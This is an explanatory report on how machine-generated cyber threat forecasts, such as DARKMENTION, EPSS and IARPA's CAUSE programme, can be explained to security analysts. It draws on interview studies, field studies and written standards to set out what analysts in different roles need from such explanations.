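# Explaining Machine-Generated Cyber Threat Forecasts to Security Analysts

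## What these forecasts are and who has to act on them

Cyber threat forecasting uses software to estimate what attackers will do in the coming days, months or years. A typical forecast gives the probability that an event will happen within a stated time. The software usually finds patterns in records of past attacks and applies them to recent events, and these patterns can be too complicated for anyone to follow. The person who receives the forecast still has to decide whether to act on it. An explanation describes how the software arrived at the forecast, to help that person decide.

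Most of the people who act on these forecasts work in or near a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and decides how to respond. A SOC works daily with alerts, which are automated warnings that something suspicious is happening or has happened, such as a laptop contacting a server that spreads malicious software. Forecasts are a newer and smaller part of the work, and they go to people with quite different jobs.

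First-line analysts read alerts as they arrive, close the false ones and pass the rest to senior colleagues. If a forecast of malicious email comes in on Monday, a first-line analyst decides whether to check the mail logs more closely that week, which would delay work on the alerts already waiting. A threat intelligence analyst studies the attackers and judges whether the forecast fits their known habits and whether to pass it on to the rest of the organisation. The vulnerability manager decides which software flaws to fix first. Fixing one may mean taking a payment system down for an evening, and moving one up the list delays others. The model maintainer keeps the forecasting software running and has to work out whether a strange forecast reflects a change in the world or a data feed that broke overnight. In a small team, one person may do several of these jobs. The consequences of a mistake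 vary considerably between roles. A first-line analyst who believes a bad forecast loses an hour or two, while a vulnerability manager who does so may interrupt a service unnecessarily.

### Three kinds of forecast

A warning is a forecast of an attack on a named organisation. *DARKMENTION* (Almukaynizi, Marin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that collected posts from more than 400 hacker forums and marketplaces and picked out mentions of known software flaws. The system learned rules from these posts and a log of past attacks. In the paper's example of a rule, if users of certain forums mention Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, there is a 40% to 50% probability that a malicious email will reach Armstrong, a pseudonym for a defence company, exactly three days later. Every day the software compared the last 24 hours of posts with its rules and turned the matches into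 warnings for a SOC.

In a test on data from July 2017, the system produced 32 warnings of malicious email to Armstrong. Ten matched an attack of the right type on the right day, and 14 of that month's 24 attacks had no matching warning. Almukaynizi and colleagues also ran a baseline that issued warnings at random, at the rate of past attacks. The baseline's warnings were right more often, 42% of the time against 31%, but it issued only about 12 and so caught about five attacks. In August all three of the system's warnings matched. In September three of 18 did, and the baseline did better overall. The test also covered a second company, and the two methods were compared on a score that combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of attacks caught. Over all attack types and months, the system beat the baseline on this score by an average of about 45% for one company and 57%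 for the other.

An analyst who received one of those July warnings should have expected it to be wrong, and would have needed to tell the ten from the twenty-two. In their experiments, Almukaynizi and colleagues counted every rule that fired. They write that in live use, human experts could evaluate each warning on a dashboard that led back to the forum posts, but they did not test how well experts would do this.

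Other forecasts concern a software flaw rather than a particular victim. Publicly known flaws are listed in a catalogue called CVE, which gives each one an identifier, and the flaws themselves are also called CVEs. Each day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit each CVE somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. A score of 0.05 on Monday means a 5% chance of exploitation in the 30 days that follow.

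Demand for such numbers comes from the volume of published vulnerabilities, very few of which attackers use. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the count of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws for which the security firm VulnCheck first found evidence of exploitation in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in those months. Attackers had used a similar share of the flaws found by AI tools, 14 of 1,061 (1.3%).

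The 1.4% compares two different sets of flaws, because many of the 495 were older CVEs, so it is not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers exploited. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, keeps the two counts separate for a related reason. Published CVEs have multiplied partly because more organisations may now issue the identifiers, which has no bearing on what attackers do. Following a single year's flaws gives a clearer measure, and VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of 2025's CVEs by the end of that year.

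The base rate is even lower over a 30-day horizon. Garrity found that roughly 200 CVEs from the first half of 2026 became known as exploited within 31 days of publication. His 1.4% figure implies that about 35,000 CVEs were published in that half-year, so the rate was about 0.6%. A vulnerability manager who sees a 5% forecast for a new CVE needs to know both that the risk is more than eight times the usual rate and that attackers will still most likely leave the CVE alone. Forecasts of this kind start from the CVE's own record, so they would have come too late for the 23% of the 495 flaws whose exploitation began on or before the day the CVE appeared.

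Projections of volumes and trends extend further ahead and do not identify victims. *Forecasting Cyber Threats and Pertinent Alleviation Technologies* (Almahmoud, 2024) projected the course of 42 types of attack up to 36 months ahead, using 11 years of monthly records of major incidents in 36 countries along with news, research papers and tweets. These projections are intended for people who choose security investments or national defence strategy, and a first-line analyst can do little with them.

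FIRST, the international association of security teams that runs EPSS, makes a related projection of how many CVEs will appear each year. It counts flaws, not attacks, and anyone can check it against the actual total. The total for 2025 was 49,972, just below the top of the predicted range, 50,000, according to Computer Weekly. Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026) puts the mid-year forecast for 2026 at about 66,000. With six weeks of the year left, the actual count was already about 50% higher. Such projections assume that past trends will continue, but monthly disclosures doubled between January and August, an increase that Google's researchers attribute partly to AI, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability Disclosures Double to 10,000 per Month* (2026).

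### The CAUSE programme

DARKMENTION was part of a larger system built for CAUSE, a research programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA presented the plan to possible contractors in January 2015, in the slides for *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE) Proposers' Day* (2015). IARPA reasoned that attackers scout and plan before they strike, while defenders tend to notice only the last stages. If the early stages left traces outside the victim's network, in online chatter or black-market sales, software might give warning hours to weeks sooner than existing methods.

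Research under IARPA's CAUSE program began in 2016. The program's page, *Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment (CAUSE)*, lists four prime contractors: BAE Systems, Charles River Analytics, Leidos and the University of Southern California. SecurityWeek's *U.S Awards Cyber Attack Prediction Program Contract to BAE Systems* reports that BAE's contract was worth $11.4 million and that the company's sensors were to search public text for emotional language, sentiment and topics of conversation. In *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018), the University of Southern California team fed signals from the web into statistical and neural-network models and checked the forecasts against attacks that two companies had intercepted.

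Outsiders had doubts about CAUSE from the start. Andrea Little Limbago, a social scientist at the security firm Endgame, told SecurityWeek that many earlier systems for forecasting political crises had yet to prove useful in operation, and questioned the reliability of dark-web sources. A month before the main research was due to end, Robert Rahmer, who managed CAUSE, told Daly (2019) that the social-media signals were promising but individually weak, and that the teams were still working on ways to combine them. A forecast built from many weak signals may have no single reason behind it, which makes it hard to explain.

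Under the 2015 plan, each warning had to include the time it was sent, a probability, and the attack's type, attacker, target and expected time. The software had to generate warnings without human filtering and attach an audit trail of the evidence. IARPA planned to score each warning on several measures. Lead time ran from the warning to the victim's incident report, and utility time from the warning to the attack. The probability score was 1 − (o − p)², where p is the probability in the warning and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not happen within seven days. Quality was worth up to four points, one each for the attack type, attacker, target and time, with partial credit. The target point, for example, was divided into quarters for the correct industry, organisation, network address and vulnerability, and each quarter counted only if the ones before it were correct.

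IARPA's worked example has an attack on 4 August 2015, which the victim reports on 10 August. Three successive warnings score as follows.

| Warning sent | Probability | Target named | Lead time | Utility time | Probability score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 25% | Business A | 9 days | 3 days | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 3 August | 40% | One network address | 7 days | 1 day | 0.64 | 3.08 |
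| 6 August | 75% | The address and the vulnerability | 4 days | 0 days | 0.94 | 3.67 |

The first probability score is 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. The first warning earns a full point for the attack type, nothing for the attacker, half a point for the target and a full point for the time. The last warning has the best probability and quality scores, but it arrives two days after the attack. It could still have helped the victim discover a break-in early. Only the vague warning, with a probability of 25%, met IARPA's goal of three days' notice, and an analyst would find it the hardest to act on without knowing the reasons for it.

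IARPA also set targets for whole systems. In the first phase, they were to catch half of the relevant events, with fewer than half of their warnings false. By the third phase, they were to catch 80% of events, with under 10% of warnings false. DARKMENTION's email warnings for July 2017 would have missed both first-phase targets, with 42% of events caught and 69% of warnings false, though DARKMENTION was only one of several components. These 2015 slides were a plan that the formal call for proposals superseded. They contain at least one error, since the targets for the mean probability score run from 2.4 to 3.2 and the score cannot exceed 1. The plan also called for potential users to judge the context that came with each warning, a less precise test than the others. By 2019 Rahmer was listing precision (the share of warnings that were right), recall (the share of events caught) and the quality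 score.

### Why a forecast is harder to explain than an alert

When software raises an alert about an email attachment, the explanation can refer to the attachment itself, which an analyst can open in an isolated machine and watch. When software forecasts an attack, there is no attachment to examine yet. The Debian rule is based on a correlation between forum posts and later emails, and the posts need not mention Armstrong. An analyst can therefore confirm that the posts exist without understanding why they would be relevant to Armstrong.

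The outcome can show whether an alert was right, but a forecast's outcome comes later and is weaker evidence. If a warning gives a 45% chance that an email will arrive and none does, the warning may still have been sound. Only a long run of forecasts shows whether the probabilities are right, and an analyst on shift has one forecast and a few days.

Sometimes nobody observes the outcome. Almahmoud points out that even the victims of cyber incidents can fail to notice them. Rahmer told Daly that establishing what had happened was one of the hard parts of CAUSE, because SOCs use so much subjective judgement in detecting, classifying and reporting events. *Malware in the Future?* (2017) forecasts the events that analysts detect, which is a more modest target than attacks but also a less stable one, since a short-staffed SOC may detect fewer. The paper suggests testing how well analysts understand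 such forecasts.

Whether a forecast about a CVE came true can depend on which list of exploited vulnerabilities is used to check it. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attackers exploiting eight flaws in a medical records program on decoy servers that VulnCheck had put online. They began exploiting five of the flaws within a day of the CVE assignments. In early December, none of the eight was in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A forecast that attackers would exploit one of these flaws within 30 days would count as correct under VulnCheck's list but not under the government's.

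A correct forecast can look wrong if defenders act on it. Suppose a SOC receives a warning, the vulnerability manager patches the flaw that night, and the attackers probe the system, find nothing and move on. The records contain no attack, so the warning counts as a false alarm. If the model maintainer later retrains the model on those records, it will learn that such signals do not precede attacks. CAUSE reduced the problem by counting intercepted attempts, such as malicious emails stopped by a filter, but an attacker who gave up before sending anything left no trace. The problem fully affects warnings about a single organisation, but it affects EPSS less because one company's patch barely changes the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere in the world.

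### Faithful and plausible explanations

The reasons for some forecasts are easy to see. For example, anyone can read the Debian rule and see what would trigger it. A model is opaque if a person cannot read it and follow how its inputs lead to its output, as with a neural network that combines thousands of numbers at once. Explaining an opaque model's forecasts requires a separate method, which can give the wrong reasons.

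An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if the reader finds it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose an opaque model gives a CVE a 20% chance of exploitation, mostly because of recent attacks on the same vendor's products. The accompanying explanation, however, is that someone has published exploit code, which hardly affected the output. A vulnerability manager finds this explanation plausible and looks up the code. It does not work, which is common enough, and VulnCheck reports that much of the AI-generated exploit code for 2025's CVEs was non-functional or fake. Because the code does not work, she dismisses a forecast that may have been sound.

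If the fake code really had produced the 20%, the same explanation would have been faithful, and she would have been right to discount the number. A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If the model had relied on the length of the flaw's written description, an explanation that accurately reported this would not persuade a vulnerability manager, but the model maintainer would want to see it.

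## What analysts say they need from an explanation

A forecast can reach an analyst as only a threat level and a confidence value, such as "high, 31%". Kazakova, Hwang and colleagues (2023) complain in *SPLAIN* that existing systems provide little more than this, and describe a program that adds reasons in plain English. Without reasons, the analyst can follow the forecast, ignore it, or redo the work behind it.

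DARKMENTION's 32 email warnings from July 2017, ten of which were right, give a rough idea of how the choices compare. Suppose, using invented times, that acting on a warning takes two extra hours with the mail logs, and that redoing the forecast, by finding the forum posts and checking the rule against past attacks, takes one hour. An analyst who acts on every warning spends 64 hours, 44 of them on false warnings. One who ignores them all spends no time but is unprepared for ten attacks. One who redoes every forecast spends 32 hours checking, plus another 20 acting on the right warnings if she sorts them perfectly. That total of 52 hours is not much less than the 64 spent acting on every warning, and it would take perfect sorting, which nobody achieves. If she could sort the warnings equally well from explanations that took ten minutes each to read, the total would fall to about 25 hours.

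If the model is opaque, the analyst cannot redo its work and can only make her own forecast from the same posts.

### The argument from distrust

The usual case for explanations starts from distrust. Analysts do not trust a system whose reasons they cannot see, and they do not use systems they do not trust. An explanation shows the reasons, so it should lead to trust and then to use. When Eriksson and Grov, in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, looked at the field in 2022, they found many studies that made this argument and none that had tested whether explanations gave security analysts what they needed. (XAI is short for explainable AI.)

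Eriksson and Grov cite an earlier study in which an analyst lost trust in a system that gave only a score. But analysts may also distrust a system because it is often wrong, and an explanation does not fix that. The practitioners Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023) wanted few false alarms as well as explanations that would help them verify an alert in its context. Providing explanations also does not ensure that analysts will use them. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, mentions an explanation tool deployed at Sandia National Laboratories that analysts hardly used and that did not make them more accurate.

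An analyst needs help deciding which warnings to trust, so raising her trust in all of them is also a doubtful goal. Most of the warnings to Armstrong were false, and an explanation that made an analyst trust them all would have done harm.

### Interviews and surveys

Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people who worked in a SOC or supported one, and showed each of them two alerts about someone scanning a network for ways in. One alert came from a hand-written rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network. Participants saw the neural network's alert both without an explanation and with explanations from SHAP and LIME, two methods that score how much each input contributed to a model's output. Each explanation listed and described the three highest-scoring inputs.

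The participants found the rule easy to understand and thought the neural network's alert required more knowledge. They did not expect either to be faster to analyse, though the researchers did not time them. One participant liked that SHAP and LIME pointed to values "I never would have thought of checking". The researchers had planned to hide the model's details, which they regarded as a matter for its developers. They were surprised that many participants wanted to know more about how the model worked in general.

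Before showing the alerts, Eriksson and Grov asked participants what makes an alert good. Participants said they should be able to act on it and see clearly what had triggered it and which addresses were internal. They also wanted to know how often the rule or model had been right before and what colleagues had concluded about earlier alerts of the same type. These answers overlap with an earlier proposal in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) that alarms should be reliable, explainable, analytical, contextual and transferable.

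*Survey Perspective* (Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey with 236 responses, some of which were generated with AI. Three graduate researchers separated the human responses from the rest, but the paper does not report how many human responses there were. A companion paper counts 248 responses and adds interviews with 24 analysts: nine who triage alerts, 11 who respond to incidents and four who hunt for threats or hold senior posts.

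Survey respondents especially valued confidence scores, links to known attackers and techniques, and a breakdown of which inputs contributed to an alert. Many had little or no experience with SHAP or similar tools, so they judged the breakdowns largely from mock-ups. In the interviews, analysts rarely mentioned using such breakdowns during live work. They wanted the main finding and the next step first. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations", one said. A SOC manager wanted confidence scores to come with "some context about how that percentage was generated", such as the past incidents behind it. Another participant complained that a popular detection product had no information about the organisation it was protecting.

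Rastogi and colleagues summarise the interviews in a curve in which trust rises with moderate detail and falls when there is too much. They produced the curve by rating analysts' statements for trust and complexity, so it reflects opinions about explanations and does not measure how well analysts worked with them.

The companion paper's abstract also reports that analysts accept explanations even when accuracy is lower. If true, this would matter for forecasts, which are often wrong, but the support for it is thin. One analyst remarked that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time in about 60% of cases, and that people would learn from experience when to rely on it. This leaves out the time lost in the other 40%. If a good explanation saves 10 minutes and a bad one wastes 20, the analyst loses two minutes per alert on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2). The remark is also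 about the accuracy of the explanation, and an analyst who accepts a less accurate explanation could still reject an inaccurate forecast.

Singh and Mulgund (2025) argue in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* that explanations shift mental effort without removing it. An article about Singh's research from the University at Buffalo School of Management, *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, which was written by AI and edited by staff, describes 32 interviews with security professionals, including threat intelligence analysts. The interviewees had fewer alerts to sort through but had to evaluate dense evidence for each one. They also asked whether they could later defend a decision to an auditor or regulator, which is a different question from whether the system was right.

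### What analysts did at work

In interviews, analysts say what they would use. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, compared this with what analysts did. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university's SOC during a 14-month study. They built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts the report an analyst must file to close the alert. Other analysts could use the assistant for the last four months. The researchers compared its drafts with the filed reports for 108 alerts.

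The first version of the assistant presented the results of its database lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. Analysts were used to attaching screenshots to their reports, so the researchers had the software capture the page behind each lookup. The language model could invent text about a lookup but could not produce images, so a screenshot had to come from the source. Analysts' use of the assistant rose from 1.4% of alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The screenshots probably explain only part of this increase, because the researchers also improved the report's layout and analysts learned to write their own instructions for the assistant.

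One analyst had said they would need to "see the pathway" to the assistant's conclusion to trust it more. In the 108 cases, analysts asked for raw evidence six times and for an explanation once. They may have had little need to ask, because the screen already showed every step of the assistant's reasoning. In one of the requests for evidence, an analyst asked where a suspicious web domain had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it. The domain appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup.

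Analysts used the assistant's evidence more than its judgement. They kept at least part of its text in 91% of cases, its verdict in 67% and its recommended action in 69%. In interviews by Rastogi and colleagues, analysts had asked for next steps more than almost anything else. But analysts using the assistant deleted the proposed action from 34 reports and recorded that none was necessary. In two of those cases, someone had already taken the action.

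The assistant had marked 40 alerts as uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of them as harmless and also deleted the stated uncertainty from those reports. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that students at the university commonly run on their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the assistant had no database in which to look it up. If a threat intelligence analyst edited a forecast in the same way, a 20% chance of exploitation might reach the vulnerability manager as a flat statement that attackers would or would not exploit the flaw.

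The results come from a single SOC, where three analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts and chose which ones to give to the assistant. The researchers also built the tool they were evaluating. Even so, this is better evidence of use than most studies offer. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

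At one company, requests varied with the role of the person asking. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that two researchers spent in a multinational's SOC, with 18 participants from the SOC and neighbouring teams. According to their workshop paper, *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, the head of security wanted rapid responses with few stopping points. The SOC director wanted help finding the systems the company owned and replacing outdated ones, and the legal team wanted to establish the causes of serious incidents faster. The analysts asked how the researchers' demonstration tool worked and how it would fit into their day. Most of these requests were for help with tasks, but the director's problem directly affects forecasts, because a vulnerability manager cannot tell whether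 a forecast about a CVE concerns her if nobody knows which machines run the software.

### Can analysts explain their own decisions?

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC 30 minutes to work through six cases from that SOC's records. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and write down why.

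The analysts got 60 of 72 decisions right. They explained 57 of these, and the researchers judged 22 (39%) of the explanations valid. (The paper's figures for the individual cases add up to 23.) Eleven analysts recognised a false alarm caused by software developers' ordinary traffic, but only one could give the reason. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight explained it correctly, helped by a database that identified the scanning machine. In a third case, some analysts wrote that the security software had recognised a file as malicious. The researchers rejected this answer because it would fit any alarm.

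Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts relied on intuition or could not express their reasoning. They also acknowledge that analysts may have known the reasons but worded them badly. Most participants said they had too little time. The paper lists one case as a false alarm but describes it in a footnote as a true alarm. Excluding this case raises the share of valid explanations to about 44%, which does not change the overall result.

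Analysts can fairly ask a machine for reasons even if they are usually right without being able to give their own, because the reasons help them decide whether to act on its forecast. A colleague's unexplained verdict gives an analyst more to go on than a machine's, because she can question him and knows how often he has been right. A good track record can partly replace reasons for a machine as well. If CVEs given a 20% chance of exploitation have been exploited about 20% of the time, over thousands of cases, a vulnerability manager can reasonably act on the number alone. A system that sends one company a few dozen warnings a month takes much longer to build such a record, so its users depend more on reasons.

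The study also gives some reason to doubt the interviews and surveys. Analysts who cannot say why an alarm was false may struggle to notice when a machine gives the wrong reason. Their preferences may therefore show which explanations are plausible but reveal little about which are faithful.

The researchers' standard for a valid answer is also useful for judging machine explanations. "The model detected elevated risk" fails it because it fits any high forecast, just as the rejected answer fitted any alarm. However, the standard is harder to apply in full to forecasts. Moosmann and colleagues could compare each answer with a recorded cause, but an attack that has not happened does not have one.

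### Needs by role

The table applies the needs analysts expressed to the four jobs that deal with forecasts. Attack techniques usually appear under their names in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods.

| Need | First-line analyst | Threat intelligence analyst | Vulnerability manager | Model maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence to check | One or two items that open quickly | The original posts and reports, with dates | Exploit code and reports of its use | Input values and the state of each data feed |
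| Confidence | A probability and the record of similar warnings | The same, plus the reliability of each source | A probability beside the usual rate for CVEs | The accuracy of past probabilities |
| Known attack techniques | The technique's name, to decide which logs to watch | Comparison with the attacker's past behaviour | What an attacker could do with the flaw | Rarely needed |
| Own systems | The mailboxes or machines at risk | Why this organisation is a likely target | Which machines run the software and who can reach them | Whether the training data covers similar organisations |
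| Next action | One step for the current shift | Whom to tell, and how urgently | Patch now, restrict access or wait | Which feed or input to investigate |

The first column has the best support, since Rastogi and colleagues interviewed nine analysts who do this work and Banstola and colleagues watched others doing it. The threat intelligence column draws on the senior analysts in the interviews, who wanted estimates of uncertainty and a record of how each explanation was produced. The vulnerability manager's column has some indirect support, because eight participants in Mink and colleagues' study assessed vulnerabilities as part of their work. The model maintainer's column is mostly inferred from what the job involves.

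The columns have limited overlap. A first-line analyst would have to scroll past most of what the model maintainer needs, so it makes sense to show a short version first and let readers open the rest, as Rastogi and colleagues recommend. The short version should include the probability, because readers may never open the longer one.

### From alerts to forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence concerns alerts. Analysts' wish for brevity should carry over to forecasts, since the same people read alerts and forecasts under the same time pressure. The need for relevance to the organisation's own systems should carry over too. An EPSS score is the same for every organisation, so each one has to add what it knows about its own machines.

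Analysts need evidence for forecasts too, but it establishes less than evidence for alerts does. A screenshot from a reputation service shows whether the service has flagged an address, but a screenshot of one of the Debian posts is weak evidence that an attack will follow. The analyst also needs to know how often attacks followed such posts in the past. Eriksson and Grov's participants asked for this kind of record as useful background to an alert, and for a forecast it is a central part of the evidence.

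The local knowledge that settled the tunnelling alerts also matters for forecasts. An analyst may know that her company has just left the market that made it a target. She can adjust the forecast for this only if the explanation includes the usual rate of attacks that the model started from.

Decisions based on forecasts may be harder to defend afterwards. If a vulnerability manager interrupts a payment system because of a forecast 20% chance of attack, there will probably be no attack, and someone may ask her to justify the interruption. She needs a record of the forecast and its reasons as they stood on the day she decided.

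Analysts' decisions create two further needs, which these studies do not report asking them about. One is to know when the risk falls within the forecast's time window, since that window may not match the reader's options. A vulnerability manager who can take the payment system down either tonight or in ten days needs to know how much of a 30-day risk falls before the later date. A first-line analyst needs to know when she can stop watching the mail logs.

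Analysts also need to know what would change the estimate. The vulnerability manager who dismissed a 20% forecast because the exploit code was fake would have benefited from being told that the estimate without the code was 19%. She would then have known that testing the code was not worth her time. If the estimate without the code had been 3%, testing it would have been the most useful thing she could do.

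Analysts have the same need when a forecast changes. In IARPA's worked example, the probability rose with each new warning. An analyst who had prepared after the first warning would want to know what caused each rise. A new offer to sell access to the company's network might require more action, but ten copies of the original forum post would not.

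## Written requirements an explanation can be held to

A company that buys forecasting software can write its analysts' needs into the contract and check the supplier's explanations against them. It can borrow much of the wording from the requirements that IARPA and a team it funded wrote for explaining cyber warnings, and from broader ones published by intelligence agencies and standards bodies. None of these documents is an adopted standard for explaining cyber forecasts, and most do not bind anyone who builds or uses such forecasts.

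### Requirements written for cyber warnings

In its 2015 plan for CAUSE, IARPA required each warning to have an audit trail "listing relevant evidence and weights". Teams also had to label warnings as related if they concerned the same attack or could not both come true. Without such labels, an analyst who received three warnings about one attack might prepare for three attacks, or treat the second and third as independent confirmation of the first.

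The slides do not define "weight." Suppose a model multiplies each signal by a fixed number and adds the results. If the multiplier for forum posts is 0.1, 20 posts contribute 2. If the multiplier for offers to sell access to the company's network is 1, one offer contributes 1. An audit trail that ranked signals by multiplier would put the offer first, while one that ranked them by contribution would put the posts first. Either would satisfy IARPA's wording. Contributions are more useful to an analyst because they show how much each signal added to the forecast she is reading, so a contract should specify them.

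IARPA's rule applied only to its research teams and did not specify how a reader would get from the warning to the evidence. Kazakova and colleagues addressed this with four tenets for SPLAIN, their program that adds plain-English reasons to warnings. The system's workings should be transparent, its terms consistent and precise, its explanations expandable from summary to detail, and its assertions justified at every level. For example, a reader who opens "high risk of malicious email" and finds "forum activity has risen" should be able to open that statement too and find the posts.

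Kazakova and colleagues conclude that the designers of each component must supply the "how" and "why" behind its results to make this possible. A buyer should therefore raise the requirement early, because a program that writes explanations cannot recover reasons that no component recorded.

They also concede that machine learning does not always provide an identifiable link between input and output. In those cases, they write, an explanation can describe only the general method, such as the model and its training data. That description would be the same for every warning from the model, so it would fail the standard that Moosmann and colleagues applied to analysts' own answers. A buyer can accept it as documentation, but it does not explain why the model issued a particular warning when it did.

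### Rules for intelligence analysts

The most detailed rules for explaining a forecast apply to human analysts. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), binds the US intelligence agencies, which must review their reports against it and train their analysts in it every year. A company's SOC doesn't have to follow it, but the rules suit cyber forecasts well because intelligence analysts also have to predict what adversaries will do from incomplete and sometimes deceptive sources.

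The directive requires a report to describe the quality and credibility of its sources, including their age, their motives and the possibility of deception. For the Debian warning, this would mean telling the analyst when the posts appeared, what their authors had done before and whether someone could have planted them. *ICD 206*, a companion directive on sourcing, requires a citation wherever an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. The warning's probability depends on both the posts and the log of past attacks, so it would need a citation to each.

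A report must also state the likelihood of an event, using words from a fixed table, and explain the uncertainty around it. ODNI distinguishes likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. Suppose attacks followed 90 of 200 earlier bursts of forum posts in one case and 9 of 20 in another. The estimated likelihood is 45% in both cases, but the first estimate deserves more confidence. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

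Confidence levels have caused trouble even with this rule. According to a research paper from the US National Intelligence University, numerous revisions of the guidance have failed to define confidence levels unambiguously or to show that they reflect uncertainty accurately. A supplier that includes a confidence value should therefore have to state exactly what it measures.

ODNI's rules on assumptions and alternatives go beyond anything in the CAUSE plan. Analysts should state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what follows if it is wrong. The Debian rule assumes that a past correlation still holds. If it does not, the analyst should fall back on the usual rate of attacks. The agencies' analysts should also assess plausible alternatives, especially when they forecast trends or consider unlikely events with serious consequences. For example, the forum's users may be discussing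 a new Debian release with no attack in mind. Finally, a report should name indicators that would change the judgement. An offer of working exploit code would make that harmless explanation less likely.

ODNI requires analysts to make clear whether a change in judgement came from new information or different reasoning. This distinction matters for software, because a forecast can rise from 20% to 30% overnight just because the supplier installed a new model.

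Software can fill in some of these items from its own records, such as the dates of posts and the number of past cases. People have to write the assumptions and alternatives, and doing this for every forecast would take too much time. About 35,000 new CVEs appeared in half a year, or roughly 190 a day, so spending five minutes on each would take about 16 hours a day. Writing them once for each rule or model, and revising them when the model changes, is more realistic. A small company that receives one or two warnings a day could have a threat intelligence analyst add a sentence to each.

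### General principles for explainable AI

In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) propose four principles for any AI system that has to be explainable. They wrote for NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, but the principles are voluntary. The system should give evidence or reasons for its output or process (explanation), and the intended readers should be able to understand the explanation (meaningful). The explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output (knowledge limits).

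The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so a supplier could satisfy it with reasons that are wrong and unreadable. Explanation accuracy is close to what this field calls faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output is right. A faithful explanation of a bad forecast can be very useful, for example by helping the model maintainer find a broken data feed.

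They also recognise a trade-off between accuracy and clarity, and they allow simple explanations to leave out detail. Deciding how much to leave out takes some care. Suppose a model starts from a usual rate of 1% and raises a CVE's forecast to 20%. Recent attacks on the vendor's products add 12 percentage points, published exploit code adds 4, and forty minor features together add 3. A short explanation could reasonably omit the minor features, but if it mentioned only the exploit code, it would hide the main reason for the increase. A contract could require the short version to name the largest contribution and state how much it leaves out.

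Knowledge limits are easy to misapply to forecasts. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that is shown a picture of an apple and should report that it found no bird. A model trained on attacks on defence companies is in a similar position if it is used to make forecasts for a hospital. But a forecast with a low probability can still be made with high confidence, because a 5% forecast may rest on thousands of past cases. A supplier that suppressed every forecast under 50% would suppress nearly all useful forecasts about CVEs, since the usual rate is about 0.6%.

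This principle also conflicts with ODNI's directive, under which analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. When outside its limits, the system could show the usual rate of attacks, labelled as such, instead of its own forecast. The hospital would then have a starting point without a false impression of precision.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) is a general guide that sorts explanation methods by their properties and relates them to the aims of users, developers, auditors, regulators and others. It helps a supplier choose a method, but it does not set a pass-or-fail test for individual explanations.

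A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defined an explanation as an expression of either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Under this definition, a supplier could explain a 20% forecast with evidence that supports 20% but played no part in the calculation. That might satisfy a vulnerability manager who only wants to know whether the number is reasonable, but it would mislead one who, like the manager with the fake exploit code, adjusts her estimate after testing the evidence. A contract that requires an "explanation" should specify that it means an account of what affected the model's forecast.

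### Records and published accuracy

ETSI, a European standards body, has published two relevant documents. Both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They define an AI system as one that generates outputs such as forecasts, so they cover forecasting software.

ETSI's *Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025) covers documentation of the system as a whole and records of what it does while running. The documentation must explain the system's purpose to a layperson, list each data source and its role, describe how the designers verify that the source is authentic, and state who is liable for correcting errors. The authenticity requirement is perhaps the hardest to meet for a forecast that depends on hacker forums, because a supplier can show that a post came from a certain forum but usually cannot show who wrote it or whether they meant it.

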